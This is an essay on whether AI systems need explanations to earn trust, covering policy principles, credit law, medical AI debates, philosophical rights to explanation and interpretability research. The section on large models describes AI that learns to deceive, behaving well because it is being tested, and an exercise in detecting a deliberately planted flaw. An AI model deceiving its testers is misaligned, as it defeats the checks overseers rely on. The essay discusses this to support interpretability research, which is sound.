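Four of the five principles are the standard ones of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. The fifth, explicability, was added. It combines intelligibility (people can understand the system) with accountability (people know who is responsible for how it works). *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) identifies making explicability a separate principle as the main novelty of the approach. A system can have either part without the other. For example, a bank could name the manager responsible for a model that nobody can understand, or publish a simple scorecard and refuse to say who approved it.

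The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted the same word, "explicability", in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. According to Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, the group called explicability crucial to creating and maintaining users' trust. It wanted people to be able to understand a system's capabilities, purpose and decisions. But the group accepted indirect measures for systems whose decisions are hard to explain, and made the need for explicability depend on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, also adopted AI principles in 2019, including one on "transparency and explainability".

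In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles for explainable AI in September 2021. A system should give reasons for its outputs, the reasons should make sense to the people receiving them, they should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should recognise the limits of what it knows. The third principle, which researchers call faithfulness, makes NIST's standard stricter than asking whether users feel more trust, because a persuasive explanation could still fail it. A companion paper on psychology from April 2021 suggested that policymakers and ordinary users need to know what an output means, while developers benefit more from an account of how the system produced it. Nannini and colleagues found this distinction loosely drawn.

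NIST's broader guide to managing AI risks, published in January 2023, lists explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The EU expert group had made a different claim, that explanations create trust in users, which experiments can test. If explainability is part of what "trustworthy" means, an unexplained system falls short however well it works and whatever experiments find. NIST was not that strict, since it recognised that interpretability may have to be weighed against accuracy or privacy. But readers could easily mistake its official list for a finding about trust.

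The most cited count of ethics codes is a survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, of 84 documents from companies, governments and research institutions. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good* reports that transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. The search covered only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, so the documents were not a random sample of world opinion.

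The figure of 73 overstates how many codes called for explanations of AI outputs, because "transparency" also covered other kinds of communication and disclosure. A 2022 survey, *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, counted explainability separately. Transparency was the most frequent principle in eight Asian countries and territories, while explainability appeared in only four: South Korea, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.

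The counts also don't show how many organisations believed that transparency leads to trust. Trust was a principle in only 33% of the documents that Jobin and colleagues examined, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. A code could still give trust as a reason for transparency without listing it as a separate principle. But Jobin and colleagues found that the codes disagreed about why each principle mattered, so some organisations probably had other reasons for demanding transparency. The counts are good evidence that transparency was a common demand by 2019, but only weak evidence of the reasons for it.

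### What the policies left unspecified

Nannini and colleagues reviewed official statements, reports, laws and technical standards from the EU, the US and the UK from 2018 onward. They found that the documents often called for explainability without specifying who should get an explanation, what it was for or what form it should take. Even the term "end-user" was ambiguous. In the loan example, it might mean the officer who operates the system or the applicant who receives the explanation. The officer needs to know when to overrule the score, while the applicant needs to know whether she can challenge it.

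Policymakers could not have copied the missing details from research, because researchers had not agreed on what makes an explanation good. The EU expert group wanted people to understand what a system was for and why its designers had built it that way, as well as how it reached its outputs. Almost all technical research dealt only with how systems reached their outputs. Many explanation methods were also unreliable or suited only to particular kinds of model. Nannini and colleagues concluded that a developer told to make a system explainable might find that no suitable method existed.

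The wording of these demands often let companies choose how to explain their systems. The 2021 first draft of the EU's AI Act required "sufficient" transparency for high-risk systems but largely left the provider to decide how to achieve it. Nannini and colleagues worried that a company with little interest in the matter would pick the easiest method, or one that highlighted the respectable parts of its system. Such an explanation could make the company look responsible without helping the person it was meant for.

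In September 2022 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed adding a right to an explanation that would cover the decision-making procedure, the main parameters and the relevant input data. That November, member states' representatives presented a text without this right. They also dropped a requirement that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret it, and put more emphasis on technical documentation and on tracing what the system had done. The Parliament and the Council had divided in much the same way over the GDPR, but this time the final Act, adopted in 2024, included a right to an explanation of some decisions. Recital 171 describes this right as a basis for exercising other rights.

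US policy relied more on voluntary guidance. The White House's nonbinding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) called for explanations suited to their purpose, their audience and the level of risk. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced in Congress the same year, would have required companies to assess their systems' effects and to tell people which factors contributed to a decision. NIST had studied explanation in more depth than most agencies, but Nannini and colleagues found little of that detail in its 2023 risk guide, which did not specify methods or distinguish the needs of different users.

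The fullest official guidance they found was *Explaining Decisions with AI*, which the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. It had separate parts for compliance staff, technical teams and managers. It showed that a public body could go well beyond stating a general principle, although the guidance was not binding.

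The review shows that many official bodies endorsed explainability before deciding what would count as achieving it. It covers only three jurisdictions, and several of the documents were still drafts, so it cannot show what legislators did later.

### Lenders, supervisors and software companies

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The duty applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Lenders must give the main reasons, and these must be specific. They cannot just tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. Lenders usually choose up to four reasons from a standard list, which includes reasons such as card balances that are too high compared with the applicant's credit limits.

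A scorecard makes the main reasons for a refusal easy to find. The loan applicant in the first example lost four points for her debts and three for her income, so the bank's main reasons are debt and then income. If the bank uses several thousand decision trees, it needs another way to find the main reasons. Shapley values also rank debt first in the two-input example, but a different reference group might change the order, and with it the letter she gets about the same refusal.

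The American rule requires less than many ethics codes do. A lender does not have to make its model understandable or trusted. It only has to give the applicant a short answer to one question after one kind of decision. This makes the rule easier to follow and enforce than a general demand for explainability, but it does not ensure that the decision was fair. Edwards and Veale cite the history of finance and credit as evidence that a right to information does not necessarily bring justice or an effective remedy.

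Companies could soon explain their models with ready-made software. In 2019 Microsoft released InterpretML, IBM released AI Explainability 360, and Google launched Explainable AI, a cloud service that calculated feature attributions for customers' models. Microsoft's package could also train interpretable models, and IBM's included methods for different audiences, including developers and people affected by a decision. These tools made explanations much easier to produce, but they could not settle questions that policymakers had left open, such as who needed an explanation and how good it had to be.

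Financial supervisors want to understand models for a different reason. They worry about model risk, the danger that a bank or insurer will lose money or harm customers because its model is wrong or staff use it badly. Canada's federal supervisor has issued a guideline on model risk that covers AI and takes effect in May 2027. In *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, a July article on the news site Digital Journal, Friesen (2026) told businesses that the deadline gave them less than a year to "prove" to regulators how their AI makes decisions. A feature attribution could not prove that without evidence that it was faithful, and even a faithful one would not show how often the model was wrong.

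## The case that AI cannot earn trust without explanations

Researchers who think trust in AI depends on explanations have had to argue for that view, whereas lawmakers could demand explanations without showing that it is true. Much of the researchers' case starts from a weakness in the obvious alternative, testing a system and trusting it if it scores well. Few of them claim that explanations are sufficient for trust, so the question is whether their arguments show that explanations are necessary or only that they help.

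### High scores for bad reasons

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

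The team decided not to use the neural networks, because a less accurate model made of readable rules had learned that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. They assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit might send asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

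A test score could not reveal the problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same kind of care as those in the training data. Rating asthmatics as low-risk therefore improved a model's score.

The team knew several ways to correct a neural network's predictions for asthmatics, but they worried because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma, because they could fix it by changing one weight.

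Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to data on 14,199 of the patients with a more flexible interpretable model:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. A doctor can look at every curve and redraw one that seems dangerous. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which combine many decision trees. The curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. Researchers on the original project had missed both patterns.

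Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that an insurer forecasting its costs would want to keep the asthma pattern, because it correctly predicts who will die under normal care. So whether the model is good enough depends on its use, even though its test score is the same for both uses.

The pneumonia case shows that a good test score is not always enough to justify trust, but it doesn't quite show that explanations are necessary. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes a reply from the philosopher Alex London that, with fuller data on treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. That is probably true, but someone first had to notice that the treatment data mattered, and in this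 case a readable rule prompted them to. The team also couldn't simply have left the question to a clinical trial, because they were still planning the trial and deciding which models were safe enough to try on patients.

The team found the problem by reading an interpretable model. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested whether a post-hoc explanation could also expose a bad reason. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

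The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf, and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the ten photographs again with LIME explanations, which showed the parts of each picture that had influenced the answer, and answered the same questions.

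| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students' trust in a bad classifier fell, which is what appropriate trust requires. But the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. It also had no good classifier, so the students may have become more suspicious in general instead of better at telling good systems from bad. The experiment suggests that explanations help, but 17 of the 27 students did not trust the classifier even before they saw an explanation.

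In another experiment, the researchers compared two classifiers that sorted online messages into those about atheism and those about Christianity. One scored 94.0% on the standard test, partly by relying on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The other, trained after the researchers removed many such words, scored 88.6%. On new web pages, the second classifier did better, scoring 69.0% to the first's 57.3%. People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, were good at picking the second classifier once they saw explanations of both.

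The researchers knew which classifier was better because they had tested both on the web pages. This better test led to the same conclusion as the explanations. Explanations are most useful when nobody has the data for the better test, or when nobody has realised that the usual test is misleading.

### Doctors who must answer for the decision

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) is a reply to medical critics who would rely on trials instead of explanations. Cinà, Röber and colleagues agree that AI systems need rigorous trials, but a trial measures how well a system works across many patients, while a doctor has to decide about one. Doctors often have to weigh conflicting evidence. For example, a scan may show what looks like an infected mass when the blood tests show no sign of infection. With only a risk score, the doctor can't tell whether it already takes the blood tests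 into account. An explanation might show her that the model treated a result she finds worrying as harmless, which would be a reason to set its prediction aside.

The critics object that doctors often can't judge whether an explanation for a single patient makes sense. Cinà and colleagues accept this for images, where a doctor who sees a kidney highlighted can't tell whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. They think the objection is much weaker for health records, because a doctor knows what a high glucose level means.

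Critics also point out that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing exactly how they work. Cinà and colleagues answer that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because someone has to understand how a complex device can fail. AI can fail in ways that a drug doesn't, for example by becoming unreliable when the data change. Blackman and Veerapen cite a system for detecting eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. This is a good argument for local testing, but the staff could have noticed that problem without an explanation.

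Cinà and colleagues mostly argue that explanations are useful. They say that explainable AI is "not a silver bullet" and doubt that its methods are mature enough for guidelines to make them a hard requirement. Their stronger claim is that doctors can connect the machine with the patient's human experience only if they understand why it acts as it does. If so, explanations are necessary for a kind of medicine that Cinà and colleagues value, but it doesn't follow that they are necessary for trust.

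An AI system that monitors emergency calls in Copenhagen shows why accuracy may not be enough in practice. It alerts the dispatcher when it detects a likely cardiac arrest. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests by themselves, and that the system alone found more, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than those who didn't, because they rarely acted on the alerts adequately.

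Amann and colleagues suspect that dispatchers did not trust the system. It didn't show which part of a call had set off an alert, so a dispatcher could not easily judge whether to believe it. It also raised many false alarms, which would have led dispatchers to ignore it even if it had explained its alerts. The trial did not include alerts with explanations, so it can't show which problem mattered more. Amann and colleagues conclude that the need for explanations has to be assessed separately for each system.

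Blackman and Veerapen collected the arguments about whether medical AI has to be explainable from 34 publications, and paired them with replies. They found no consensus and no trend over time. These are some of the pairs that bear most directly on trust and responsibility:

| Argument that explanations are necessary | Reply |
|---|---|
| Patients can't trust their lives to decisions whose reasoning nobody can follow. | Doctors can trust a tool they know to be accurate, and patients trust technology their doctors recommend. |
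| A doctor who disagrees with a black box has no rational way to settle the disagreement. | The output is one piece of information, which the doctor still has to weigh using her expertise and the patient's values. |
| A doctor facing a lawsuit could not justify having followed or rejected an unexplained output. | Doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners that they don't fully understand. |
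| Patients can't give informed consent unless someone explains how the system reached its recommendation. | Consent requires knowing the risks and benefits of a treatment, not how it works. |

Blackman and Veerapen reject some of the replies. They think patients should not leave the question of trust entirely to their doctors, and they find the MRI comparison poor because radiologists understand the physics of the scanner. They prefer to compare AI with clinical guidelines, which doctors use critically even though about half the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. They conclude that the arguments do not show that explanations are necessary as long as a doctor makes the decision. But they find a compelling case against black boxes that decide by themselves, and complain that many defenders of explainability treat the two situations alike.

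Their conclusion depends heavily on doctors checking the system well. To argue against the idea that explanations let doctors catch errors, they cite research finding that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. But that finding also weakens their own case for relying on a doctor to supervise a black box.

### What institutions owe the people they judge

A patient or loan applicant may want reasons even if the system is accurate. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people explanations as a matter of fairness, whatever the law says. On her account, people have a right to something if it protects an important and widespread interest from a serious threat, does so better than the alternatives, and does not impose too great a burden.

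The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to look after oneself within a system of rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and challenging mistakes. Kafka's Josef K., whom the state executes without telling him the charge, can do none of these things. Vredenburgh thinks informed self-advocacy matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them, such as courts, welfare agencies and many employers. In Washington, D.C., teachers lost their jobs partly because of a complex, secret scoring model that nobody could explain to them.

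Most people need an explanation to recognise evidence of unfair treatment, which weakens the objection that they need only the evidence. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom several employers rejected after personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people who learned only the score would not know what it was supposed to measure or whether it was a fair basis for hiring. They would need to know the employer's reasons for using it.

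The explanations Vredenburgh has in mind are less detailed than many in explainable AI. She thinks institutions should state their main rules, give the reasons for them, and tell people what generally leads to the outcomes the rules reward. For example, a bank might tell the loan applicant how it scores applicants and what tends to make people repay. People should also have access to free expert help in using the information.

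The Australian government looked for welfare overpayments with an algorithm that spread each recipient's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $4,000 a month for six months and nothing for the other six would appear to have earned $2,000 every month, and might get a false debt notice for the months without work. Once people knew the general method, they could correct such mistakes without an explanation of how the algorithm had handled their own case.

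If Vredenburgh's argument works, certain institutions cannot be fair and legitimate without giving explanations. That does not mean people will trust an institution that gives them, or that its system is accurate. But if a trustworthy bank has to treat applicants fairly as well as predict defaults, then on her view it could not earn trust without explaining its decisions. She does not think explanations are enough, since an explanation is useless to someone who has no way to appeal.

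Other philosophers disagree about how far such duties extend. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, which opaque systems may make impossible. *No right to an explanation* (2025) argues instead that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision. Another objection to Vredenburgh's argument is that it relies on techniques that describe a complex model with simpler rules. If those rules are inaccurate, people may plan their lives around the wrong ones. She replies that institutions should not use an opaque system to hand out serious harms or entitlements when people have no chance to learn how to comply with its rules.

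### Looking inside large models

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, makes a similar case about much more powerful AI. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he argues that many of the risks of AI come from developers not understanding their own systems. Training produces a model's internal mechanisms without anyone designing them, so developers can't reliably predict what it will do. Testing its behaviour may not help if the model has learned to deceive people. Amodei compares such testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

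This objection to testing goes further than the pneumonia case, where the test misled people because the patients had already received good care. A deceptive model might behave well *because* it was being tested, so more tests of the same kind would only make people more confident in it.

Amodei puts his hope in mechanistic interpretability, but a single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found that a method called a sparse autoencoder could pick out combinations of neurons that correspond to clearer concepts, known as features. Anthropic found more than 30 million of these features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

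Researchers can also strengthen a feature and see what changes. Strengthening one for the Golden Gate Bridge made a model keep bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than a plausible story about the model, because it shows that the feature affects what the model does. Researchers have also traced some chains of features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin.

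The long-term goal is a kind of brain scan that would find most of a model's serious problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In an early trial, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. As Amodei reports it, the result shows that the tools can help, but not that the teams needed them.

Amodei comes closest to saying that understanding is necessary when he writes about future systems that are highly autonomous and central to the economy and national security. He calls it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". But he also says that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", and wants developers to use it alongside other safety methods. Anthropic already sells models that it only partly understands, so he evidently does not think that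 every use of AI has to wait for full understanding. He also has a commercial interest in the argument, since Anthropic hopes to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations.

This also differs from DARPA's hope that users would learn from a system's explanations when to trust it. Few users could make sense of millions of features, so most would have to trust the specialists who ran the scan. Those specialists might work for the company selling the model.

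Amodei's own forecasts suggest that the scan may come too late. In April 2025 he expected it to work reliably within five to ten years, although Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. In "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay that Fortune (2026) reported on in January, he wrote that powerful AI might arrive within one to two years. He acknowledged that progress might not continue at the same pace (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). If it does continue at that pace, people will have to decide whether to trust these systems before anyone can explain them in the way he thinks necessary.

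## The case for relying on testing or simpler models instead

A hospital or bank deciding on an AI system this year cannot wait for the brain scan that Amodei hopes for. Some researchers think it should not rely on today's post-hoc explanations either, but they disagree on the alternative. Some would judge a black box by its performance in tests, a position Grote calls reliabilism in *The Allure of Simplicity*. Others would replace the black box with an interpretable model wherever they can.

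### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex London defended testing by comparing medical AI with the rest of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century and still aren't certain why it works. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know the relevant causes well. London thinks it is a mistake to hold doctors or their software to that standard, because doctors often know less about the causes of a disease.

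Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A that researchers hoped would protect them. More of them got lung cancer, and more of them died, than in the comparison group. London concludes that where theory is this unreliable, careful testing is better evidence than an explanation of why something should work.

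He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". Suppose 1,000 patients at a hospital have a cancer that shows up on a scan. A black box that detects 92% of cases would miss 80 of them, while an interpretable model that detects 88% would miss 120. To justify choosing the interpretable model, the hospital would need a benefit large enough to make up for missing cancer in 40 more patients.

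London thinks a black box should have to do more than perform well in development before doctors trust it. He thinks regulators should limit an AI system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, just as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test the system on data from several places and look for circumstances in which it stops working. Before doctors use it, he wants a trial to compare it with normal care and measure what happens to patients.

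Lithium is a good counterexample to the claim that trust always requires an explanation, since doctors had good reason to use it without one. It is weaker evidence that AI can be trusted without explanations, because a lithium tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, while a model's results may depend on the local cameras or on how staff fill in records. Cinà and colleagues made a similar reply. London's demand for tests in several places partly addresses this difference, but it makes testing an AI system more work than the comparison with drugs suggests.

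The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues more generally in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, which makes them hard to use in solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. People usually want it for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. In her view, calling the difficulty a "black box problem" mistakes one possible solution for the problem itself.

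For example, a bank can check for discrimination without explaining any refusals, by comparing refusal rates for equally creditworthy men and women. Krishnan's argument works less well when people also want understanding. In Vredenburgh's account of fair institutions, people need to know the rules to plan their lives around them, and they could not learn the rules from good test results.

### Explanations that create false understanding

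London and Krishnan argue that people can often do without explanations. Other critics argue that post-hoc explanations may do harm in health care. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) explain that developers produce them by training a second algorithm to imitate the black box's outputs with a simpler formula, which the doctor then sees. The formula may not give the actual reasons for the prediction, but it may leave the doctor feeling that she understands the system, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

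They expect this feeling to make some doctors overconfident. People like to fit facts into a story, and a short list of reasons makes that easy. They also doubt that explanations help show who is to blame for a mistake. A modern system may contain several black boxes, so an investigator would have to piece together several approximations, any of which might be wrong.

If regulators approved only systems that a simple formula could imitate well, developers would have to avoid the models that are hardest to imitate. Babic and colleagues think this would matter little for predictions from a few entries in a medical record, where complex models have no great advantage. But it could reduce accuracy for scans and genetic data.

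In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to bring trust, transparency or less bias when a doctor is deciding about an individual patient. They would prefer developers to validate systems thoroughly, both on their own data and on data from elsewhere. Their objection is to current methods, so it might not apply to better ones.

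Babic and colleagues explain how a doctor could trust a system she doesn't understand. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, but they know that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it and that other experts monitor it. Doctors could trust AI in the same way, provided the regulator has checked that the system works. In 2021 that was often doubtful, because the FDA had cleared most AI-based devices through a route that requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A doctor who relied on that clearance would have had weaker grounds for trust than the comparison with drugs implies, so Babic and colleagues call for more trials of riskier devices.

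They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see what the system does. A doctor might ask what the risk would be if the patient were ten years younger. LIME queries the black box in much the same way but then fits a simpler formula to the answers, whereas here the doctor sees the answers directly. So even people who reject post-hoc explanations see some value in learning how a model behaves around a particular case.

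*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the black box's reasoning. An approximation might help doctors form a better working idea of what the system does, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions. A London Underground map is wrong about distances, but it still gets people to the right station. The comparison supports this argument only if the explanation is wrong about things that don't matter to the doctor, and she usually can't tell whether that is so.

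### Performance in organ transplantation

In April 2026 the European Society for Organ Transplantation took up the case for testing, stating in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) that trust in AI should rest on "performance, not promise". Transplant teams make urgent decisions that they often can't reverse, and donated organs are scarce, so a bad prediction can lead to a patient's death.

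The society wants developers to report a model's performance in more detail than a single accuracy score. It wants separate results for different groups of patients, including groups that are rare in the training data, and for hospitals that did not help build the model. It also wants developers to report calibration, which is how well predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of losing a new kidney, about 20 of them will lose it. A model can rank patients correctly and still be badly calibrated, for instance by doubling everyone's risk. In the society's view, the most convincing evidence would be that patients do better, or doctors make better decisions, with the model than under current practice.

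The society accepts that feature attributions such as SHAP have shown promise in transplant models. But it cites evidence that when an AI system is wrong, an explanation can make doctors more confident and their decisions worse. It therefore holds that explanations need testing too, and that they can't replace evidence that a system works.

The statement is good evidence of what specialists now ask for, though not of what makes doctors trust a system. The working group included surgeons, data scientists, ethicists and patients, who agreed on the wording through discussion, without a formal vote. The group also admits that few AI tools have reached routine use in transplantation, so most of the performance it wants to see has yet to be demonstrated.

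Babic and colleagues would not accept a black box for deciding who gets a scarce treatment, a kind of decision that transplantation also involves. They imagine a system that decides which patients with kidney damage get one of a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use an interpretable model there, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients competing for treatment should be able to know the rules in advance. By the same reasoning, a surgeon might use a black box to estimate the fat in a donated liver from a photograph, as long as the rules for who receives the liver are public.

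### When explanation takes too long

The case for testing becomes stronger if explanation sometimes fails even between honest people who want it to succeed. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* uses a mathematical model to argue that it can. An explainer knows a certain number of concepts, *N*, and wants to explain one of them. The listener shares *K* of the others. To succeed, the explainer has to find a shared concept and build a path from it to the new one. In the simplest version, the explainer tries concepts one at a time without knowing which are shared, and the expected number of attempts is

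*N* / (*K* + 1)

If an explainer knows 300 concepts, of which 9 are shared, an explanation takes 30 attempts on average. With only 2 shared, it takes 100. An expert who knew 3,000 concepts and shared the same 9 would need 300 attempts, so an explainer who knows more needs more attempts when the number of shared concepts stays the same.

Each attempt to explain takes time, and each failure suggests that the two have less in common. Suppose the explainer starts with no idea how much they share. The chance that the next attempt will work is a half at first, about a third after one failure and about a quarter after two. If a successful explanation is worth £10 to them and each attempt costs £3, the first two attempts are worth making because their expected benefits (£5 and £3.33) exceed the cost, but the third (£2.50) is not. They should stop after two failures, even if there is a shared concept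 they haven't found.

At that point the listener has to reject the information or take it on trust. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* treats trust as an inferior substitute for understanding, because someone who accepts a conclusion on trust can't easily adapt it to a new situation. It recommends that AI systems build track records that people can check, as calculators have, and suggests this may favour specialised systems over general ones. It also warns that a language model's fluent but false explanations can lead people to trust it, and that they may then stop asking for real ones.

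The model makes explanation easier than it really is, since the listener accepts any chain of reasoning, however long. But it also makes explanation too hard, because the explainer searches almost blindly. A teacher or a chatbot could begin by asking what the listener already knows, which would greatly reduce the number of attempts. The argument shows that it can be rational to stop explaining before succeeding, but the formula is a poor guide to how often this happens with real AI systems.

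### What tests miss

The main objection to relying on tests is that a model can score highly despite a fault nobody thought to test for, as in the pneumonia project. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from chest X-rays. Zech and colleagues found that their neural network was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the X-ray machine, not the patient's lungs.

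Hospitals often use portable machines for patients who are too ill to be moved, so the word "portable" on an image can help a model predict disease. The word would also help on test images from the same hospital, but the model would become less reliable when the hospital bought new machines or another hospital adopted it. Rudin thinks that with an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, such a fault would never go unnoticed. That claim is too strong, since someone still has to look at the explanation and see what is wrong with it. But a person who sees "portable" highlighted can recognise the problem without having suspected it beforehand, which an ordinary accuracy test does not allow.

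Defenders of testing have three answers. Developers can test a system at hospitals with different equipment and patients, which would probably have exposed the "portable" shortcut. They can run a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients or doctors get the system's help. A trial can show that patients are doing worse even if nobody has guessed why. Hospitals can keep checking the system once it is in use. Kourounis and colleagues want hospitals to agree in advance what results would require action, and to recalibrate or suspend a system whose performance slips.

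These answers meet much of the objection, but they work badly for rare faults. If a trial of 3,000 patients finds no case of a particular serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean 1,000 errors among a million patients. Monitoring could find these errors only after they had begun, and in transplantation it may take years to learn that a prediction was wrong. Amodei's worry about deceptive models is even harder to address, since such a model might pass every trial.

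A trial also applies only to the version of the system that researchers tested, and a system that keeps learning after release may no longer match that version. Kourounis and colleagues point out that regulators approve medical AI as a fixed product, with reviewed updates, and have not settled how to handle systems that keep learning.

Some of these faults would be visible in an interpretable model before any patient was at risk, which is a large part of the case for using one. Rudin also argues against explaining black boxes at all.

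### Why Rudin would replace the black box

Like Babic and colleagues, Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, starts from the fact that a post-hoc explanation, in the most common sense of the term, is a second model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, the bank could use the explanation to make its decisions instead. So a simpler explanation that can't replace the black box must be wrong somewhere. Babic and colleagues respond by dropping the explanation and keeping the black box, while Rudin would drop the black box.

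Rudin next argues that even if explanations are usually right, people can't trust their own explanation, or the black box behind it, if they can't know whether that explanation is correct. Suppose a bank has refused 1,000 applicants, and the simple model it uses to explain the black box's decisions agrees on 900 of them. The simple model would have approved the other 100, so its reasons can't be the reasons they were refused.

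This step needs more argument, because the bank could run both models, find the 100 decisions on which they disagree, and withhold the explanations for those. It can't as easily check whether the two models based the other 900 decisions on the same factors, and Rudin's main example shows why that matters.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race played a part in the formula, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race at all. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that includes race could match the scores fairly well without using the same inputs. If so, a judge who read "high risk because he is black" would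 be misled about how COMPAS produced the score, even if the formula matched it accurately.

An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much. The COMPAS score doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge has to factor it in herself, and to do that sensibly she needs to know what the score already includes, which she could check if the model were interpretable.

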